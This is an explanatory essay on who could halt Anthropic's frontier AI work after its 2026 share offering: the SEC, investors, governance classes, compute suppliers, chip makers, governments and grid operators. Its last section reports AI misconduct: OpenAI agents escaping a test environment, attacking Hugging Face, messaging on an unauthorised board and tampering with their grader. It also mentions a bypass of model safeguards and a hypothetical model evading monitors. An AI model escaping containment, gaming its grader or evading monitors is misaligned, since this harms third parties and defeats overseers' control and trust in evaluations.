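The SEC reviews whether a company has told investors what they need to know. It has no mandate to judge whether the business is safe to run, so a company can sell shares in a dangerous business if it describes the danger accurately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

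The process took under six months:

1. On 1 June, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft. At this stage SEC staff may ask a company to clarify its accounting, support its claims or say more about its risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* counts five confidential amendments.
2. On 26 October, Anthropic published the filing. A company must do this at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of sales meetings with large investors, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*.
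3. On 2 November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results. On 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing, it added a price range of $70 to $78 and started the roadshow.
4. On 18 November, it set the final price at $83. Trading began the next morning.

The SEC's power to block an offering by default depends on the company's consent. Under the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing. Companies normally waive this rule and let the SEC choose the date, as Anthropic did on the cover of its S-1. A company could withdraw the waiver, and the SEC would then need a formal order to prevent the sale.

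The SEC can issue a stop order if the registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that investors need. It must first notify the company and offer it a hearing within 15 days. The SEC can issue the order even after the shares are on sale, but must lift it once the company corrects the statement. The company can also appeal the order to a federal court.

A stop order against Anthropic would thus have required evidence that the company had misled investors about its models, for instance by hiding a serious accident. Even then, the order would have stopped only the share sale. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It could have used that money to keep training models while it rewrote its registration statement.

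Now that Anthropic has listed, the SEC can also suspend trading in its shares for up to ten business days, without a prior hearing, if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC can act quickly, but this power doesn't extend to the company's research either.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The first is that its models have acted in unintended or misaligned ways, including taking harmful actions nobody asked for, and may do so again. Anthropic also warned that AI-assisted research could improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*.

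Anthropic plans to pursue that research anyway. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, describes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. It also said any slowdown would have to be industry-wide, although it would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not. In a November amendment, it added that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own policy.

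Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. Anthropic still disclosed in the filing that it considers self-improving AI risky and intends to build it. Securities law requires only that it disclose both to investors.

The filing is also the best source for how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. The table of obligations in the October filing was blank, but analysts later worked out a total of about $800 billion from the filing. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that much of the spending extends to 2045, so the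 September figure covers a different period. Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under agreements without fixed amounts.

Anthropic must pay at least $252 billion of this, or 28% of the $900.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. That is the sum of its contracts with Google ($111 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31 billion), which The Wall Street Journal took from the draft prospectus and Mowshowitz quotes. The true share is probably much higher. The Journal counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements, excluding large equipment leases, and found that Anthropic could not cancel most of them.

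### Who can overrule the managers

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share; 49.9% of votes on general matters in total |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of three directors |
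| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Public shareholders cannot win a vote that the founders oppose, even if they all vote together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can settle an ordinary question. Amodei could lose such a vote, but only to colleagues who have worked with him for years. Each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote. A founder could therefore keep that vote with little money at stake in the company, and might care less than other shareholders about what a pause would cost.

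Shareholders do not vote on training runs. The board can overrule the managers on those, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic designed the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to replace their four directors with people willing to act, and the new majority could then order a halt or appoint another chief executive.

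On paper, this is one of the broadest powers to stop a leading developer held by anyone outside its management. It covers release, internal use, training and new compute contracts, and the trustees can use it without first proving anything in court. If they had replacements ready, they might be able to act within days.

It might not work so smoothly. The trust agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the company's arrangements in October, so outsiders could not tell what the trustees had a right to know. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant, so the other six directors could have split three against three, and the chief executive would have broken the tie under the rules at the time. The trust could have weakened its own majority by being slow to fill a seat.

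The trustees' and directors' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations but would need specialists to tell them whether a training run was dangerous. Anthropic also uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee.

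The trust can be overruled. Before the listing, nobody could convert its special share into an ordinary one without its consent, and loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. Employees would therefore matter a great deal in a dispute, as they did at OpenAI. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's employees might side with a trust that had good evidence of danger, but many also own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

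### Refusing to provide more money

Investors' most direct power is to stop funding the company, but they have just given it about $105 billion. Added to the September balance, that makes roughly $237 billion. Anthropic and its founders raised $81.3 billion in the public offering, and chip makers and other partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The $105 billion excludes the founders' sales and the banks' fees.

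Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If the rest came due evenly, Anthropic would owe about $9.8 billion a month from October 2027 through 2030.

If every investor refused to provide more money and every customer left, Anthropic could still meet these commitments for about 29 months, until early 2029, assuming it had no other expenses. Without the share sale, it could have done so for about 18 months. It does have salaries and other costs, but it also had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, and its operations brought in more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year. Investors who wanted to slow Anthropic by withholding money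 needed to do so before November, and even then it would have taken a long time to work.

A refusal would affect future growth sooner, because Anthropic might sign fewer contracts for data centres that open in 2029 or 2030 if it doubted it could raise the money. Investors already had some influence of this kind before the listing. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, several told Anthropic to aim for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion, partly because they worried about AI spending. Anthropic lowered its price expectations, but its stated commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the two November amendments.

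Some funding conditions also penalise the company for growing too slowly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A pause long enough to hurt sales could therefore make the company's financing more expensive when it had less income.

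### Suing the company

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives executives a strong reason to disclose risks. But the court awards money and does not order the company to run its business differently.

The amount also depends on the share price. Section 11 compensates investors for losses measured from the price they paid, up to the offering price. At $126, the closing price on 4 December, someone who bought at $83 has no loss to claim. At the low of $73.85 on 25 November, the loss was $9.15 a share, or about $9 billion if it applied to all 980 million shares. That would be a huge settlement, but less than 4% of Anthropic's cash after the offering. Given the 93 pages of risks, investors would also find it difficult to argue that they had not been warned about misaligned models.

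Shareholders who object to a pause face a different obstacle, which is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law protects the directors' decision on that balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

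If Anthropic's board stopped training for six months because engineers could not explain why a model was evading its monitors, a shareholder could not win a lawsuit just by showing that the pause cost $20 billion. Anthropic also told investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Fear of shareholder lawsuits is therefore a weak reason to continue dangerous work.

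The same law protects a board that decides to continue. If an investor sued over a refusal to pause, the directors could answer that they had considered the risks and judged that humanity would be better off with Anthropic in the lead. A court would probably accept this unless the directors had ignored the evidence or had a conflict of interest. People who own no shares cannot sue over the balancing duty. For shareholders, access to the court is not the main difficulty, because at a listed company a group needs only $2 million of stock to sue over the duty, or about 16,000 Anthropic shares at $126.

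Public benefit law also adds less protection for a pause than its supporters sometimes suggest. Delaware judges already avoid second-guessing honest business decisions at ordinary companies, and their boards could defend a safety pause as good for long-term profits. Public benefit status helps most when a pause would clearly hurt shareholders even in the long run, because directors don't have to claim that it would benefit them.

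### Selling the shares

When investors sell shares to each other, Anthropic neither gains nor loses cash. A lower share price hurts employees and makes future fundraising more expensive. At $126 a share, Anthropic would have to issue new shares equal to about 3% of the company to raise $50 billion. At half that price, it would have to issue about 6%. The extra dilution would annoy existing owners, but it wouldn't prevent a well-funded company from training a model.

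Many of the buyers will also invest regardless of how Anthropic behaves. Index funds, which buy whatever is in a list of large companies, may take up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year, according to an estimate cited by Khaleej Times. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and largest holders up to a year, with some exceptions. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market analysis, predicts that the first of these restrictions will end on 15 December, allowing up to 303 million shares to be sold.

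On 30 November Anthropic said it would postpone the pre-training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to meet safety goals. Its shares rose by almost 16% that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions other possible causes, including expected encryption research, rumours of strong November sales and the stock's addition to several global indexes. The rise is some evidence against the idea that any delay will cause a crash, though it does not prove that investors reward caution. A six-week delay leaves the company's products on sale, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year without a better model.

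### Disclosure against fixed costs

Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results and answer for misleading statements about its business. This helps regulators as well as investors, because an attorney general investigating whether the company ignored a danger can compare its internal documents with what it told shareholders. The public also knows much more than it did before the filing about the company's compute commitments and who can overrule its trust.

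Quarterly results also create pressure. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, which financial reporters described as a steep slowdown because the previous quarter's growth had been 144%. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Headlines like these would appear without a listing, but executives now see the effect on the share price within minutes.

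Fixed costs probably influence Anthropic more than headlines do. At its third-quarter pace, a year's revenue would fall slightly short of the compute bill for the coming year. From late 2027 Anthropic will owe about $117 billion a year under contracts it has already signed, and revenue must rise roughly 70% from the third-quarter pace to cover them. Anthropic could afford a short pause because it could stop a training run and use the chips to serve customers instead. A long pause would put the needed growth at risk if rivals kept releasing better models. The listing did not create this problem, since Anthropic signed most of these contracts before it had public shareholders, but the money it raised makes larger commitments possible.

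Disclosure also made it harder for critics to get the offering postponed on safety grounds. They would have needed to show the SEC that Anthropic had misled investors, and the company had already disclosed its most obvious contradiction, that it warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it.

Mowshowitz's complaint that the filing plays down the danger comes closer to a reason for the SEC to act. But the filing does briefly mention that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so officials would have had to argue that the emphasis alone misled investors.

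### Bostrom's case for broad ownership

Some people want more public ownership of AI companies for reasons other than control. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that private companies develop AGI under government regulation, with their shares open to investors around the world. People in many countries would then share in the profits, and foreign governments would have less reason to fear or sabotage a project their own citizens partly owned. Bostrom also considered the model more practical than a new international laboratory, because companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist.

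Anthropic's listing is a small step towards this model. But only about 9% of the company is available for public trading, and people with no savings cannot buy shares. Investors also have a claim on the company's value but lack the votes to direct it. Bostrom could fairly reply that regulators should handle safety, and that selling shares widely is meant to spread wealth and reduce conflict between countries.

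Under that reply, the model works only if a government is willing to stop a company that millions of people own. Anthropic was worth $1.72 trillion on 4 December, so an order that cut its share price by 10% would cost shareholders $172 billion. Broad ownership might reduce foreign governments' fears of an American AI company, but it would also give many more voters a financial reason to oppose a halt.

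## Chip makers and data centre owners who could cut off computing power

Anthropic's chip makers and data centre owners could affect the computing power it uses for training and internal research. They could act sooner than its investors, who could make it harder for the company to buy computing power several years from now. SpaceX is the supplier best placed to do this. It rents Anthropic a large amount of computing power and will soon be able to end the contracts without giving a reason. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said what might make him end them.

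### Stopping new chips and ending a lease

A chip maker can limit how fast a developer's compute grows by refusing to sell to it, but it cannot take back chips it has already sold. A data centre owner can remove compute the developer already uses by ending its lease, possibly in the middle of a training run.

A hypothetical developer runs 1,000,000 identical chips and adds 50,000 a month. It rents 250,000 of the chips it runs from one landlord, who can end the lease on 90 days' notice. It also has two months' worth of new chips in its warehouse. The table shows how many thousand chips it would be running if the chip maker stopped deliveries today, if the landlord gave notice today, or if both did, assuming it found no replacements.

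| | Today | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Deliveries stop | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Lease ends | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,100 | 850 | 850 | 850 |

Stopping deliveries has no effect for two months. After a year, the developer has 31% fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, but still 10% more than it has today. Ending the lease has no effect for three months, then removes 22% of the chips at once. New deliveries make up that loss by month 8. Only doing both leaves the developer with fewer chips after a year than it has today.

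Better software would offset some of this. If over the year it doubled the work each chip could do, the 850,000 chips left in the last row would do as much as 1.7 million do today. The developer could keep improving its models, though more slowly than if it had kept all its chips.

### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). SpaceX had trained its own AI model, Grok, there before moving the training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and been impressed. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the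 xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

The contract probably does not contain this right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the companies' press release did not mention it. SpaceX also left it out of its June summary of the agreements for investors, in *S-1/A#2*. Musk returned to the subject on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*, he said he would end the contracts if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", and pointed out that either party could terminate them. He may therefore have meant only the ordinary termination right all along.

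An ordinary termination right is easier to use than a clause about harm, because SpaceX would not have to claim that Claude had harmed anyone, let alone prove it in court. But SpaceX would have to give notice, so Musk could not use the right to immediately stop a training run that alarmed him.

The companies' public statements differ on how long the lease lasts. In its first prospectus, on 20 May, SpaceX said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk said SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He described a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice after that, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He said SpaceX asked for the short term because it might need the chips back.

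Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, reported that SpaceX amended its prospectus on 1 June to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk's account matches the prospectus if he was counting the notice period. Taken literally, his account would have guaranteed Anthropic about 270 days.

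The two companies enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus in September put the possible spending at $84.5 billion, and the public version of 26 October put it at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered, which it thought would happen in December. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026, when the total was $5.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

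Under the terms in Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, neither company can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' written notice. Infobae calculates that the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest. If Musk had decided on 5 December that Anthropic was a danger to the world, Anthropic would have kept the chips for almost five more months under one agreement and almost seven under the other. From spring onwards, he would need about three months to cut Anthropic off. He has also promised a "reasonable off-ramp", which could take longer.

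Anthropic would keep its models and data under the agreements, so it could copy its model weights to another data centre before the lease ended. It told investors that it manages its compute as one shared pool, so it would also decide which work to give up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute spending to serve customers and at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If a landlord took away a quarter of that compute, Anthropic could protect its customers and cut research by more than a third, or drop nearly all its paying customers and leave research untouched. A landlord can affect training and internal use, which few government agencies can, but it cannot direct the cut at the work the landlord considers dangerous.

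SpaceX could also use the chips for Grok. It told its investors that the agreements let it move capacity back to its own projects if needed. Anthropic would then slow down while a competitor sped up, and the total compute going into frontier AI would stay about the same.

### How far other suppliers could fill the gap

Anthropic has several other large suppliers, most with much firmer contracts. The figures below come from its October prospectus, in which the minimums for Google and Microsoft are higher than in the September draft. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent.

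| Supplier | Main chips | Spending | Who can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent over five-year leases | Neither side, except after a default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
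| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic, after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |

Anthropic uses four families of chips (it is adding AMD's), which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Engineers have to adapt software written for one family before it runs well on another, and Anthropic has already done much of that work.

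Finding enough spare chips would be harder. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, and that capacity bought at short notice usually costs more. Musk says SpaceX can bring a data centre online in eight or nine months while competitors need two and a half years, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. He has an obvious interest in that comparison, but even eight or nine months is about three times the notice period.

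The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Musk replied that small blocks were getting cheaper while the large connected blocks used for training were getting more expensive, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. If he is right, Anthropic could replace lost capacity for answering customers' questions more easily than lost capacity for training.

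Musk's leverage over Anthropic will probably be greatest just after the initial periods end, and will shrink as the company's other capacity arrives. Anthropic's Microsoft contract started in November, and it expects more TPUs from Broadcom and its first AMD chips in 2027. It is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centres, which separates its hardware commitments from its building commitments.

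Anthropic might end the lease first. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, circulated in November, suggested that Anthropic would not extend the SpaceX deal beyond mid-2027. Musk says Anthropic told him the opposite, and that it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. That is almost six times SpaceX's total of 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Neither company has announced such an order.

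A data centre owner might also give notice to end a contract just to get more money. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could terminate its contract with Anthropic and offer the same chips back at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the clause "works both ways", since Anthropic could leave if compute became cheap. If an owner cited safety as its reason for ending a contract, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it actually wanted a higher price.

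### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell its models through their cloud services and develop competing models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the two companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic warned investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power.

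Amazon and Google have conflicting incentives that don't depend on how dangerous Anthropic's models are. As rivals, they could gain by keeping scarce chips for their own models and giving safety as the reason. As Anthropic's investors, landlords and distributors, they make money when it grows, so they have a reason to keep supplying it even if they see something alarming. In June, Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It told Anthropic and then officials, who had to decide what to do, and Anthropic kept its chips.

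Musk has less reason to protect Anthropic's growth because SpaceX competes with it, but he would still lose a lot by ending the lease. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Most of the rent is profit because SpaceX has already paid for the data centres. Colossus reportedly ran at less than half its capacity in 2025 (IBTimes UK, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*), and in August 2026 Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The investment manager Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

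If Musk did change it, few people could stop him. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of its votes after its share sale in June. That much control is unusual among the people outside Anthropic who could reduce its compute.

If SpaceX cut off one AI company because Musk disapproved of its models, its other customers would want longer contracts or a different supplier. Google, for example, rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, on similar exit terms.

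Cloud companies have cut off customers quickly when the business at stake was small. In January 2021 Amazon gave Parler, a social network, about a day's notice before suspending its hosting over posts that encouraged violence, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore it. Amazon could read those posts, but a data centre owner usually cannot see what a frontier developer's training run is producing and would have to rely on the developer, a whistleblower or the press to find out. No supplier is known to have cut off a frontier developer over the danger of its models.

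### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

The argument for governing AI through its hardware got its best-known statement from Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms:

- Large data centres use so much electricity and equipment that outsiders can detect them.
- A supplier can withhold a chip, while anyone can copy an algorithm.
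- Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The 2024 paper "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes that governments use compute to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources towards beneficial work, and enforce rules. One of its more speculative ideas is hardware that would run a risky training job only if several parties approved it. The paper also warns that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms would gradually let people do more with fewer chips.

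Since then, developers have come to depend less on a single chip designer. Nvidia is still the largest, but it could not stop Anthropic's growth alone, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia also has little control over chips it has already delivered. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should never contain a "kill switch", because hackers could exploit it.

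TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, is much harder to avoid. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. If it refused to make chips for all four, Anthropic's long list of suppliers would be little help. Data centres would keep receiving chips from earlier batches for a while, because chips take months to manufacture and package. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. If ASML stopped selling them, TSMC could keep using the machines it had, although it would eventually need ASML's spare parts and engineers. The effect could take years to reach AI developers.

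If TSMC or ASML cut off supply, every leading American developer would lose growth in computing power at roughly the same time, and no rival would get the chips. That is an advantage over ending a single developer's lease. But a cut-off would also hit makers of phones, computers and other products, and both companies have even less commercial reason to attempt one than SpaceX does.

### What the three governments could do

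The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has never let it sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The US government also has influence over ASML, because the machines contain American technology. It claims authority over some chips made abroad with American tools too, and used that authority in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

These governments have used their powers mainly against China. US export law would be hard to use against an American developer, because a chip on its way to a data centre in Memphis is not leaving the country. Taiwan could in principle refuse to license exports to the developer, but it relies on the United States for its security and would have little reason to provoke Washington. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which Taiwan's export licences would not cover.

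Congress has been considering several bills on chips, most of them also about China. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export, and would make exporters report diverted chips. One way to verify location is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip had not reached China, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing.

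The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to those countries. This could have sped up American developers. Neither bill would let officials stop deliveries to a data centre inside the United States.

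Location tracking might still be useful later, because a government would need to know where chips were to limit a developer's total compute or to monitor chips under a treaty. To stop domestic deliveries today, officials would have to persuade chip makers to cooperate or broadly interpret an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act, whose power to allocate materials is untested.

### Electricity, grid connections and permits

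SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that chips, data centres and electricity are the main physical limits on AI's growth. US electricity generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, and grew by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. But Musk said in October that he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 gigawatts of computing capacity online by the end of 2027, starting from 1.7. He named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the constraints.

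Local officials can slow the growth of computing power by refusing or delaying permits. Two SpaceX projects face public hearings on 9 December: a $50 billion computing campus in Cochise County, Arizona, and a $24 billion gas plant and computing site in Texas. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium on new data centre approvals.

At Musk's construction speed, a refusal in December would not reduce SpaceX's capacity until August or September 2027. For a company that takes two and a half years to build, it would have no effect until mid-2029. In the meantime, the developer could look for a friendlier county.

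Permit rules are meant to let an authority block a project by withholding consent, but a company can sometimes build first. Willison notes that the gas turbines at Colossus initially ran without Clean Air Act permits because the operator classified them as temporary. Generating power on site also makes a data centre less dependent on the local grid.

Grid operators decide when and under what conditions other sites can connect. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Regulators could make a developer wait longer or pay more, but their job is to protect the grid and its customers, and they have no expertise in judging AI models.

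Cutting power to a running data centre would stop its computing within minutes. A 2025 Texas law lets grid operators require large new users to reduce their consumption, but only when a shortage of electricity creates an emergency.

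## The developers' slowdown of 2026 and the lawsuits over it

A developer's managers can stop a training run faster than any supplier or official. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted AI development to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some of their own work. AI subscribers are suing the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down together, though the companies have published no such agreement. A group of nonprofits is asking another court to stop the companies from building more capable models.

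### How the companies came to call for a slowdown

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, which alarmed people across the industry. About 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

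On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories disagreed on many points. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

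Altman did not sign, but in an interview released the same day he said companies might have to slow down anyway, in a way that did not "feel like collusion" (AFP, *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'*, 2026). By early September, Pachocki was hoping for voluntary slowdowns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

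A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and called for a pause. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he never explained how he arrived at that forecast.

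Amodei proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said that day that they agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supports slowing down. But New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) notes that the five men differ on how to do it.

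### What they agreed

The public replies to Amodei contained no speed limit, capability threshold or starting date. Musk replied, "Dario is right". OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), but no terms have become public.

The companies did sign a document at the White House on 29 September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, plus OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nadella attended without signing. Each company developing frontier models promised to:

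- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

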